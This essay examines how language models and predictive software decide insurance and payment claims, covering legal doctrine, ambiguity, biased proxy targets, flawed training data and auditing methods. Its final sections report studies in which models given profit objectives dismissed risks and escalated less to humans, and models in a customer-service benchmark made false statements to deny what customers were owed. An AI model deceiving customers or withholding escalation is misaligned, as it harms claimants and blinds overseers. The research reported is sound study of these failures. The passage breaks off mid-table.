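Keeton's test also depends on what customers expect, which insurers rarely measure but language models might help estimate. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published studies of ordinary people's judgments, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions by models. The models reproduced the main patterns, though they were better at identifying which factors mattered to people than at estimating how much each mattered. Those patterns included a tendency to judge hidden fees more enforceable than fair, which is a concern for using models to apply Keeton's test. A survey respondent who believes that the fine print always binds, or a model simulating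 one, may answer that the creamery has no claim, even though Keeton's doctrine exists to protect such people from the fine print.

### Employer plans

Most working-age Americans with private health coverage get it through an employer, usually in a plan governed by a federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA). ERISA requires the people who run a plan to follow its documents and to act solely in the interest of its members and their families, in order to provide benefits and pay reasonable expenses. This rules out saving money for the insurer's sake. It doesn't settle a conflict between a patient who wants another week of rehabilitation and the other members whose contributions would pay for it, because the duty is owed to all of them.

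The Supreme Court has also let plan administrators decide much of what a plan's terms mean. In *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), it held that judges should decide benefit disputes afresh unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret the terms. Employers and insurers responded by writing that discretion into their plans. Under such a plan, a judge normally upholds the administrator's decision if it was reasonable, even if the judge would have decided differently.

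Several federal appeals courts have concluded that the rule against the drafter does not apply in such cases. If a clause has two reasonable readings, the patient should therefore win under an individual policy, but the administrator may win under an employer plan with the same wording. Many states have banned these discretion clauses in the policies that insurers sell, but the bans don't apply to employers that pay claims from their own funds.

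When a court defers to an administrator, the law permits more than one answer and leaves the administrator to choose. If software makes the administrator's decisions, whoever designed or instructed the software makes that choice. This is a serious problem for the view that the system only applies the rules.

The court constrained that choice somewhat in *MetLife v. Glenn* (2008). MetLife both decided and paid disability claims for employees of the retailer Sears. It encouraged Wanda Glenn, who had a heart condition, to apply for federal disability benefits on the ground that she could not work, but later decided, when assessing her claim under the Sears plan, that she could do a desk job. The justices held that an insurer in this double role has a conflict of interest, which judges must weigh as one factor among several. The conflict matters less if the insurer keeps its claims staff separate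 from people concerned with the firm's finances, or penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they benefit. An insurer could build the second safeguard into software by counting both wrongful denials and wrongful payments as errors. The court did not say how much weight each kind of error should get.

### Who bears the loss from a bad payment

Banks have less room to choose, because public rules often determine who bears the loss, regardless of the customer's contract. The main rule for American debit cards and electronic transfers is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft can lose at most $50. After that, the limit is $500, and a customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose whatever the thief takes from then on. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer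 was authorised. Carelessness doesn't raise the limits, even if the customer wrote her PIN on the card.

These limits protect people only against unauthorised transfers. If a scammer persuades a customer to send the money herself, she has usually authorised the payment, and Regulation E gives her no right to a refund.

In October 2024, the UK began requiring payment firms to reimburse consumers whom fraudsters trick into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100 from the reimbursement. It can refuse a claim if it proves the customer was grossly negligent, but not if the customer's vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves.

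Two customers who lose the same amount to the same scam can therefore get opposite results in London and New York. In both places, lawmakers and regulators have already weighed the customer's carelessness against the bank's ability to prevent fraud, so the bank's software doesn't decide who should bear such losses. Different rules cover the $80 knee brace that never arrived. If the buyer paid by credit card, US law treats the missing delivery as a billing error that the card issuer must investigate.

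Health insurance would benefit from more rules of this kind. A legislature can't list every treatment, but it can decide who must prove what and who pays when the evidence is evenly balanced. That would leave the software less discretion, although someone would still have to apply the remaining vague words.

### Words that still need judgment

"Medically necessary" is the obvious example. A common definition in American plans requires care to follow generally accepted standards of medical practice and to be clinically appropriate in type, extent, site and duration. The care must also not be mainly for the patient's convenience, or cost more than an alternative likely to work as well.

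Each phrase raises a question about the rehabilitation patient who lives up two flights of stairs. Is another week in the hospital a convenience if she would otherwise be stuck in her flat? Do home nursing visits count as an alternative that works as well if they would help her recover but not get her down the stairs? Two doctors could agree on every fact about her knee and balance and still disagree about whether the plan should pay.

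The answer may also depend on which rules govern her plan. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) collects 8,311 documents relevant to American coverage decisions, including laws, contracts, medical guidelines and past appeals. Gartner points out that an appeal might succeed under Medicare's rules but fail under those of New York's Medicaid programme for people on low incomes. If the file doesn't record which programme covers the patient, there may be no correct answer to predict.

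"Gross negligence" causes similar trouble for British banks. It means carelessness well beyond ordinary negligence, which still covers a wide range of conduct. Suppose a caller claims to work for the bank's fraud team and tells a retired customer that her savings are in danger. He says her banking app will show a scam warning and tells her to ignore it. She does, and sends him £20,000. The warning was clear, but the fraudster had explained it away in advance. The burden of proof doesn't help much, because the facts are agreed and the dispute is over how careful a frightened person ought to be.

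The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described general words as having a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. Most claims fall in the core, where the insurer's argument is largely right. In the penumbra, even experts with the same materials reach opposite results. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 489 US Supreme Court cases in which some justices wrote a dissent from the court's opinion. They attribute many such disagreements to differences in how much weight the justices gave to the text, its purpose, earlier decisions and moral principle. Supreme Court cases are much harder than ordinary insurance claims, but an insurer with millions of claims will also have many hard ones, and most of those will never reach an appeals court.

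### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

The best-known attempt to settle the meaning of an insurance term with a chatbot is in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Snell, an Alabama landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's garden. He dug a pit, built retaining walls, added a wooden border and assembled the trampoline. A few years later, a girl fell and hit her face on the wood, and her father sued Snell. Snell's liability policy covered injuries arising from his "landscaping" but did not define the word, and his insurer refused to defend him.

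Under Alabama law, the policyholder must prove that a claim falls within the coverage, while the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies. The court classified the landscaping clause as a limit on coverage, so Snell had to prove that the claim was covered.

The court then avoided deciding what "landscaping" meant. When Snell applied for the policy, he had answered "No" to a question about whether he built or installed recreational or playground equipment. Alabama law treats the application as part of the contract, so the court held that his claim failed even if "landscaping" was ambiguous and he got the benefit of the doubt.

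Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about how he had tried to work out what "landscaping" meant. Dictionaries didn't settle it. Some definitions seemed to require plants or other natural features, which would exclude paths and lighting, and others required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a garden to keep water away from the house. Photographs of the trampoline made him feel that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't explain why. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and got a broad definition that included paths, fences and water features. ChatGPT also answered yes when asked directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. Google's Bard gave a less definite answer about the trampoline.

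Newsom suggested that such models might be one useful tool among several, because they learn from enormous amounts of everyday writing. He did not propose letting them decide cases, and he worried that he might trust an answer because it matched his own impression.

The case shows two risks for a claims system. The first is that an insurer that asks a model about a single word can get a sensible answer and still decide the claim wrongly. ChatGPT's answer on the disputed word favoured Snell, yet he had no coverage because of a ticked box on a form that wasn't included in the query. The second is that a confident yes or no from a chatbot hides evidence that a word is ambiguous. When a careful judge like Newsom spends hours on a word and can't find a controlling definition, that is some evidence of ambiguity, and it may be all a policyholder needs under the rule that ambiguous terms are read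 against the drafter.

### When a model settles on one meaning

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this problem ambiguity collapse. It happens when a language model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and produces just one, bypassing the ways people usually argue about meaning and justify their choice. The definition covers both terms with several distinct meanings and terms with no sharp boundary, such as "tall".

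The paper acknowledges that people also settle on one meaning all the time. It argues that models differ because one system answers huge numbers of questions, users tend to treat its polished answers as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure to appeal to. The answer may also present a value judgment as a definition. If a reviewer reads in a model's answer that a week in the hospital "is not medically necessary", the reviewer may take this as a medical fact when it is actually a judgment about how much the stairs should count.

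A single model can hide the ambiguity in a policy by reading it the same way every time. This matters more in insurance than in most fields because the rule that unclear terms are read against the drafter applies only if someone notices that there are two reasonable readings. Suppose half of an insurer's adjusters would read a clause one way and half the other. Their decisions would conflict, and sooner or later a manager or a lawyer would see that the clause was unclear. If one model reads the clause in the insurer's favor in every file, the decisions are consistent and nobody inside the company has a reason to look. The patients get letters stating what the policy means, and most won't know that another reading was available.

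The argument is mainly conceptual, and the paper does not measure how often models reduce ambiguous wording to a single reading in claims work. A model can also list several readings when asked. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors accept that a system must often pick one interpretation to be useful, and an insurer must eventually pay or refuse. The danger is that the model picks one before anyone has checked whether the law resolves the ambiguity in the policyholder's favor.

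### What the experiments found

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant test. It gave 15 models 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies, each in nine versions. In one scenario, a minor accident damages a driver's GPS device, and the question is whether the device counts as a car "accessory". Only the form of the question changed between versions, for example from "is he covered, yes or no?" to "do you agree that he is not covered?"

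Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment in all nine versions of the prompt. With the simplest wording, three models gave the same verdict on every scenario, whatever the facts. For two large Llama models, changing a statement that the person was covered to one that he was not moved the share of "covered" judgments by about 45 percentage points. The researchers warn that someone who wanted a particular result could keep changing the prompt until they got it. An insurer could do the same by accident if its staff tried several prompts and kept the one that produced the lowest costs.

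The better models were more consistent than the headline number suggests. GPT-4, the strongest of the group, gave the same judgment in all nine versions of just five scenarios, but it did so in at least seven versions for 125 of the 138. Some versions would confuse many people, such as asking whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered. The models were also old or small and had to answer without reasoning first, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's best models would change their judgments.

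The comparison with people is more useful. About 1,300 Americans had judged the same scenarios in an earlier study. With the prompt wording that worked best and a cutoff that the researchers fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view 83% of the time. Always guessing "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one scenario, an artist filled her bath with paint, the bath cracked, and paint damaged her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering this as an escape of water from an "internal source", but only 17% of people favoured coverage. People in the earlier study could also answer "can't decide", while the models had to choose yes or no, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the models could recognise an ambiguous clause.

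In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026) tested language models on ten simplified life insurance contracts and 58 scenarios, such as a suicide 13 months after the policy began. A contract that excludes suicide for 12 months would pay the full benefit, while one that excludes it for 24 months would not. The models could roughly judge coverage from the contract text, but they were less reliable when the answer depended on the exact scope of the contract or when they had to identify the clause that justified it. This is a risk for claimants, because someone whose denial letter cites the wrong clause will struggle to argue for another reading of the right one. A formal database of the contract terms handled the same questions more reliably, although somebody has to decide what each clause means before entering it. The contracts were artificial and the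 questions had fairly definite answers, so real disputes could be harder.

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed in *Generative Interpretation* (2023) that courts could use language models to read contracts, and law professors have debated the idea since. Their opening example was an insurance dispute worth tens of billions of dollars over whether "flood" included water damage caused by human negligence. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein replied in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt could reverse the results in such experiments. They added that even a method that gave stable answers might consistently measure the wrong thing.

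The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by the same two proponents. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause of a real contract, described a dispute that the clause would decide, and asked readers to choose the right outcome from four options. The hidden clause provided a known correct answer, which most research on interpretation lacks. Ordinary people chose correctly about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. The models also did well in a further test on more than 100 other contracts. When the researchers changed other terms in a contract, the models' predictions moved in the direction the new terms implied, which suggests that the predictions were based on the document and not just on standard clauses.

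This result undercuts any claim that models can't read contracts, but it applies only partly to insurance claims. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual, though that still beat every human group. According to the paper, the method also reveals little about points on which the parties disagreed or about openly moral questions. In insurance, the insurer writes the policy and the customer seldom negotiates it. A model that is good at predicting the usual commercial term may therefore fill a gap with whatever insurers usually write, even when the law would resolve the doubt in the customer's favor.

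One of the hidden clauses entitled a talent agency to its commission for a cancelled concert unless the agency's own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. A good model might work out that the contract contains such an exception, but it would still have to decide what counts as gross negligence.

### Telling a model how to read

Other experiments suggest that models apply clear legal rules strictly, perhaps too strictly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, though it had some influence on the judges. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture by Posner, describes a later test about which state's law should govern a dispute.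 In that test, models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges varied. Posner thought this consistency might also be a weakness, since law students apply rules rigidly too and few people would want them as judges.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found the same rigidity in a larger set of about 50,000 decisions by laypeople, legal professionals and three models. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide justly, while people balanced the two. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

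Strictness has advantages for claimants, because a patient who writes a poor appeal letter gets the same reading as one who writes a moving letter. But the finding also means that a few words in the instructions can greatly affect decisions. A system told to "apply the policy as written" might decide claims very differently from one told to "reach a fair result." Neither instruction clearly covers doctrines such as reasonable expectations, which are part of the law in some states and exist to soften the written terms.

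An insurer can give its model more exact directions. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had a panel of models judge 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations against general written principles. The models often disagreed, but their judgments became more consistent when the researchers rewrote unclear principles or told the models which method of interpretation to use, much as courts follow established rules for reading statutes. The study did not involve insurance claims, but an insurer could try the same approach by instructing its model to read unclear terms in the policyholder's favour.

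The insurer would do better, though, to look for disagreement before refining its internal guidance. If it first refines the guidance until every model agrees, it may remove the disagreement that would have revealed an ambiguous policy, while leaving the customer's contract just as unclear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) offers a method in which a varied group of raters considers realistic cases and judges whether a written rule permits each one and whether it prohibits it. The more the raters disagree, the higher the rule's ambiguity score. An insurer could show the rehabilitation patient's file to doctors, adjusters and ordinary members of the plan. The score depends on which raters and cases the insurer picks, so a panel made up only of its own reviewers could miss the reading that a customer would find natural.

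The system also needs a way to report doubt. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of advanced AI models, describes a test in which the model can answer yes, no or "it's ambiguous" when asked whether a policy covers a claim. The test labels a case ambiguous when ordinary people strongly disagreed about it. In a separate test on finding defects in contracts, the paper prioritizes catching as many as possible, because a reviewer can easily dismiss a false alarm but may never discover a missed problem. The same reasoning applies to unclear insurance terms, until reviewers get so many warnings that they stop reading them.

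When the system flags a clause as ambiguous, the right reading depends on which law governs the claim. For an individual policy, the reading that favours the patient is usually right. Under an employer plan that gives its administrator discretion, the law may allow either reading, and someone has to choose which one the system uses.

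## Why can a system depart from its written policy?

Even if an insurer decides how to read an unclear clause, sets a payment threshold and publishes both, its system may still decide claims differently. When the system uses a predictive model or a language model, the cause is often its training. The developer may have trained the model to predict something other than what the policy promises, or trained it on data that contains past mistakes. A model can also make the right decision for the wrong reason, and nobody notices until it gets a different claim wrong.

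### Predicting a stand-in

The earlier example, where cost stood in for medical need, comes from care management programmes, which give extra attention to patients with complex health needs. Many American health systems choose these patients with commercial software, and *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The software gave each patient a risk score. It automatically identified patients in the 97th percentile or above for enrolment and left the choice open to a doctor's advice for those from the 55th to the 96th, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

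Predicting costs made Black patients look healthier than they were, because they had less access to care and so cost less. Using costs was a fairly reasonable choice, since no database records future health needs and sick people usually cost more. Among patients at the 97th percentile of predicted cost, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias.

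The software did predict costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so anyone who checked the predictions against costs would have found nothing wrong. Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias* that the manufacturer defended the algorithm as accurate for its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure that underserved patients got effective care. The defence is partly right, but it doesn't help a hospital that uses a cost score to measure need.

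The manufacturer also confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, and worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined costs with chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 84% according to HealthExec, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. Two US senators wrote to the heads of major insurers, but Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. Obermeyer proposed requiring developers to state what their software predicts, so that nobody could sell a cost predictor as a measure of "health needs". The Biden administration later extended federal anti-discrimination rules to decision tools, including those that insurers use to review care. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* describes the rules as in flux because of lawsuits and administrative changes.

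*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how an average can hide this kind of error. The study used synthetic records that the original researchers had released, and converted the commercial score into a prediction of each patient's number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the true average of 1.36. But the predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, which made up about a third of the records, and too high for the healthier groups. The underestimated group included about half of the Black patients' records, compared with a third of the white patients'. Within that group, the score also underestimated illness more for Black patients than for white patients.

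The researchers then trained two models that differed only in whether they predicted cost or health. Predicting health reduced the gap between Black and white patients by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, which a check on race alone would have missed. These figures come from synthetic data, so they may not match the original patients.

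More data about each patient doesn't necessarily help a model find the patients who are most ill. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used the same released records to train two models to predict future costs. One model used 150 facts about each patient, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 about current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the size of the programme. The extra facts made the larger model better at predicting spending, but they also led it to rank expensive patients above ill ones.

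A system that decides claims is likely to learn from what the insurer paid before, as a stand-in for what the policy covers. Bair (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that a system trained on this record can reproduce old inequities even when the written coverage criteria are neutral. Payments depend partly on whether a patient could see a specialist, faced a language barrier or knew how prior authorization works. If a hospital has an excellent billing department, its name may also help a model predict whether the insurer will pay, although the name has nothing to do with what the contract covers. Adding the name would then improve the model's test score but could make its decisions worse.

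### Old mistakes in the training data

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims in a year and 100 of the denials are wrongful. Patients appeal ten of these and win eight, and the insurer corrects those eight in its records. The other 92 wrongful denials stay in the records as correct ones, and a model trained on the records learns to deny similar claims.

Testing the model against the same records won't reveal the problem. The records now contain 992 denials, about 9% of them wrongful, and a model that reproduced them all would get a perfect score. A better model that paid the 92 valid claims would score lower, because the test would count each payment as wrongful.

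In the example, 10% of denials are wrong, but the appeals don't reveal that either. The overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that the insurer reverses, is 80%, which could suggest that most denials are wrong. But those reversals are only 0.8% of all denials, which could suggest that almost none are.

More appeals would leave fewer errors in the data. If patients appealed half of the wrongful denials and won at the same rate, 60 errors would remain, and if they appealed all of them, 20 would. But the corrections would still go mainly to people who tend to appeal, so a model could learn to pay their claims and keep denying similar claims from everyone else.

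The example is invented, but the pattern is realistic. Mello and colleagues report that nearly 82% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage were at least partly overturned, though patients appeal only a small fraction of denials. They warn that AI can entrench past errors by treating old denials as "true" signals of what is appropriate. Some tools also predict which appeals will succeed. If such a tool learns from an insurer's past behaviour, it may encourage the insurer to repeat unjustified denials that were not overturned before. Even a denial that was correct at the time can mislead a model if the insurer has since changed its coverage rules.

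Mello told KFF Health News that AI trained on the present system could "replicate a bad human system", but said the team had also found "real positives alongside the risks". AI can approve clear requests quickly and help doctors' offices send in complete ones. Stanford Health Policy explains that insurers often rely on summaries prepared by non-clinical staff. Software can find the relevant records and check that nothing is missing before a request goes out. It can also identify the denials most likely to be overturned, draft the appeals, and make insurers' letters easier to understand.

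Better requests and more appeals would also leave fewer wrongful denials in the training data, so these uses of AI could partly offset the problem. Whether they do is unknown, because there are no public data on whether AI has made insurance decisions better or worse overall.

To find the 92 errors, an insurer needs to have reviewers who haven't seen the original decisions reapply the coverage rules to a sample of denials that nobody appealed. Training a larger model on the same records can't find them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly recommend that, for stand-in targets in general, the real outcome be measured for a small group, which may be too small to train a model but still large enough to test one.

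### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

A claim usually has to meet every condition for payment, so failing one is enough for a correct denial. Suppose a patient's policy has expired. The system overlooks this and denies the claim because it wrongly concludes that her treatment was unnecessary. The denial is correct, but the same mistake would produce a wrongful denial for a patient who had the same treatment and a valid policy.

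*InsClaimBench*, the test of language models described earlier, gives some idea of how often models make mistakes of this kind but still decide correctly. It contains 3,780 synthetic claims, with an average of about 23 true-or-false questions per claim. The six models reached the right decision but misjudged at least one question in 48% to 67% of all claims, depending on the model. Kimi K2.6 decided the most claims correctly, at 80%, but got the decision and every question right in only about 13%.

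| Share correct | Six models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 87–95% | 94% |
| Every question in a claim | 15–37% | 92% |
| Decision to pay or refuse | 74–80% | 97% |

The scores in the second row are low mostly because a model must answer all 23 questions about a claim correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 95.5% of individual questions correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all 23 right in about 35% of claims, close to the actual 37%. The four experts, who judged a sample of about 10% of the claim families, were no better on individual questions, but they got a larger share of files entirely right because their mistakes fell in a few files, while the best model's were spread over most of its files.

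In 44% of the property claims where the question arose, GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged whether an expense fell under an exclusion. Its error rate on that question was almost the same in claims where its final decision was right.

The researchers also made 3,405 pairs of claims by changing facts in a file so that the answer to a chosen question reversed. Sometimes this should also have changed the judgment on a larger part of the claim, such as whether the policy covered the cause of the loss. In these cases, models that had judged that part correctly before the change got it wrong afterwards 29% to 40% of the time.

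The models made the payment decisions in a separate step, so a wrong answer may not have influenced the decision. But an insurer that used the answers to explain its decisions could still give a false explanation for a correct denial.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the files and was also one of the models tested. This seems to have made little difference, because the models' accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point when a DeepSeek model wrote the files instead. A more serious limit is that real claims files are messier, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary claims work. The researchers also kept most of their rules and formulas private, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how they handled debatable clauses.

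### Working out the values from the decisions

If nobody can read a system's values in its code, an auditor can try to infer them from its decisions. One method is to change a single fact in a file and see whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses this method to test how models prioritise patients. The researchers give a model a medical case, then repeat it with the same symptoms and vital signs but one added phrase, for example that the patient has no insurance. Because a language model's answers can vary by chance, an auditor should run each version many times.

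An auditor can test whether a claims system responds to facts that should matter, as well as to facts that shouldn't. For the rehabilitation patient, the auditor could add a sentence saying that she lives alone up two flights of stairs. If the system approves the extra week equally often with and without that sentence, it is giving these home circumstances no weight in her case, even if the insurer's stated policy is to consider them.

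In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on simulated insurance decisions. They asked GPT-4o, an older model, to act as an insurer's medical reviewer and choose how to rebuild a patient's tongue after cancer surgery, either with a tissue flap from the forearm or with a simpler, cheaper skin graft. The researchers kept the medical facts the same, varied the patient's background and told the model to be unbiased. Over 19,900 runs, approval rates differed widely between groups. The model approved the flap for 73% of 30-year-old Asian men, 60% of white men and 30% of Black men of the same age.

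The model's explanations sometimes included age but left out race and sex. They gave better function as the reason for some patients and lower cost or faster recovery for others. Anyone who read only the explanations would have missed the racial pattern, which is a good reason to test decisions directly.

In another test, the researchers added details about the tumour and the surgeon's view that the flap would work better. The model then chose the flap in 99% to 100% of cases for every combination of age, sex and race. This suggests that patients' backgrounds had more influence when the medical facts left the choice open. But the surgeon's opinion left little to decide, so the result doesn't show that more information would remove the bias from a close case. The model still approved the flap for only 60% of patients who used illegal drugs.

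A difference between paired cases isn't always improper. Smoking can affect healing, so a reviewer might reasonably consider it, but GPT-4o cited poor healing as a reason for the flap in some cases and against it in others. The effect of one fact can also depend on the rest of the file. When the profiles gave age, sex and race, the model approved the flap much more often for white patients than for Hispanic patients. When the profiles gave high socioeconomic status instead of sex, it approved the flap for 24% of white patients and 34% of Hispanic patients. One set of pairs therefore can't establish how a model treats a group in general.

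To learn how a system weighs the two kinds of error, an auditor can work backwards from its payment threshold. Under the formula given earlier, a threshold *t* implies that

weight of a wrongful payment / weight of a wrongful denial = *t* / (1 − *t*).

A system that pays only when the probability of coverage is above 0.8 treats a wrongful payment as four times as bad as a wrongful denial, because 0.8 / 0.2 is 4. A threshold of 0.95 treats it as 19 times as bad. If an insurer promises to weigh both errors equally but its system uses a threshold of 0.8, the insurer has departed from its stated policy.

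To find the threshold, the auditor needs a set of doubtful claims and an independent estimate of the probability that the contract covers each one. The auditor then looks for the probability at which the system switches from refusing to paying. For a language model, this might be the point at which it pays half the time. Repeating the test with small and large claims would show whether the system requires more certainty before paying larger amounts. Testing different kinds of claim and patient separately is also useful, because a harsh threshold for one group and a lenient one for another can average out to a threshold that looks reasonable.

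The result depends on accurate probabilities. If the contract covers just 60% of the claims that the auditor rated at 0.8, the implied ratio is 1.5, not 4. Past decisions are a poor source for these estimates because using them would reintroduce the 92 hidden errors from the earlier example. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which can't detect bias in the outcomes it uses as the correct answers.

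Even with perfect independent estimates of how likely each claim is to be covered, an auditor can't tell from the decisions alone how the system weighs errors and how it estimates coverage. Suppose it pays only the claims that the contract is more than 80% likely to cover. It may be treating wrongful payments as four times as bad as wrongful denials, or it may be weighing both errors equally but estimating a 50% chance of coverage when the true chance is 80%. The insurer would need to change the threshold in the first case and correct the estimates in the second. If a predictive model reports its probabilities, the auditor can check them against the independent estimates. That is harder with a language model, because the probability it gives when asked may not be the one it used to decide.

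The ratio also doesn't show whether anyone intended it. A manager may have asked for a strict system, the model may have learned from years of wrongful denials, or a developer may have left a default setting in place. The auditor would need to see the instructions and the training records to find out which.

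## Do language models take on the company's goals or add their own?

The company that deploys a language model, called the operator, gives it standing instructions before any claim arrives. An auditor who reads them may find lines that have nothing to do with coverage, such as an instruction to keep costs down or a statement that the model reports to the head of finance. Experiments suggest that lines like these change how some models judge doubtful cases, and that models also have leanings no operator asked for. All of the experiments used simulated cases, so they don't show how common the problem is in real claims departments.

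### An instruction to maximise profit

In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) measured how a short paragraph of ordinary business language affects a model's judgment. Eight models played an assistant to the finance chief and board of a fictional maker of household cleaners. In each trial the model read one document, then reported what it had found, how serious it was and whether the board should hear about it.

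The three documents concerned workplace and product safety, not insurance claims. One recorded accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. Another showed near misses clustering on one shift, and the third described a cleaning product whose eye-irritation score fell exactly on the line between two warning categories. In each, a company expert offered a reassuring explanation that a competent reviewer could reasonably have accepted or questioned.

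A third of the trials had no business objective. In another third, the instructions made profitability the model's "primary objective" and warned it against both escalating trivial matters and missing serious ones. In the remaining third, the instructions also listed the costs of each mistake. There were 3,600 trials, 50 for each combination.

The share of judgments that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points under the plain profit instruction, and recommendations to escalate to the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Spelling out the costs of both mistakes helped little, if at all. Dismissive judgments still rose by 5.4 points, and escalation fell to 66.0%.

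The models acknowledged the risks in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without the instruction. With the instruction, the share of reasoning that argued escalating made financial sense, for example because an accident would cost more than an investigation, fell from 56% to 46%. The share that used financial arguments to dismiss the concern rose from 24% to 36%. The models also rated the same facts as less severe, but the form didn't separate danger to people from danger to the business, so some of them may simply have read the question differently.

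In claims work, the closest equivalent to telling the board is passing a file to a nurse or physician. On the near-miss document, dismissive judgments rose by only one point, but escalation fell by 10.5 points. An insurer that checks only its system's final decisions could miss a drop in the number of files the system passes to a person.

A separate study of 3,240 trials on four models compared different objectives, without the warnings about escalating too much or too little. Maximising profit raised dismissive judgments by 8.3 points, maximising efficiency or growth raised them by 9.7, and even "sound business judgment" raised them by 7.2. An objective combining profit with safety raised them by 6.4 points, which just missed statistical significance. An objective that mentioned only safety had no detectable effect (0.6 points).

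So treats the safety result as evidence that the models did something worse than follow orders. If they had simply pursued whatever objective they were given, So argues, the safety objective should have made them more cautious. A critic could reply that the models already treated safety as part of the job, but they had room for more caution, because they nearly always accepted the reassuring view on the eye-irritation document even without a business objective. Whatever the explanation, an insurer shouldn't assume that adding "and treat claimants fairly" to a cost target will cancel the target's effect.

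The effect also varied widely between models. The profit instruction raised dismissive judgments by 20.7 points in OpenAI's o4-mini but had little effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model. In a follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when the model reasoned for longer. Newer models that reason for longer may therefore be less susceptible, though the follow-up had only ten trials per condition.

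Every model escalated when the danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard, so the instruction had no effect in those cases. In claims work, any effect would therefore probably appear in the minority of claims that are disputed. A repeat of the experiment in five other industries found an average rise of 12 points. The rise in healthcare was 5.8 points, too small for that part of the study to distinguish from chance.

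### Withholding what the company owes

The safety documents had no single right answer, so a model that accepted the reassuring view wasn't necessarily wrong. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test of 112 cases in which a written rule determines the right answer. The cases cover eight kinds of customer service, including health-insurance claims, billing disputes, and retail and airline refunds. In 64 cases the company owes the customer what they ask for, and in the other 48 it can properly refuse.

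The model first reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the company owes. The main results count only conversations that follow a correct answer, so if the model then denies the entitlement, ignorance is unlikely to be the reason. The same model then receives one of three private notes and chats with a simulated customer. One note tells it to resolve the request accurately. Another gives it a business reason to withhold what the company owes but doesn't mention lying. A third orders it to deny the entitlement and make up a reason. The researchers count a false statement only if a separate model, GPT-5.1, quotes it from the conversation.

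With the neutral note, each of the 16 models with reported results made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations. Across all 18 models, the average was about 24% with the business reason and 69% with the order to deceive. The table gives the rates for ten models when the customer began with medium trust.

| Model | False claims with a business reason only | False claims with an order to deceive |
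|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0% |
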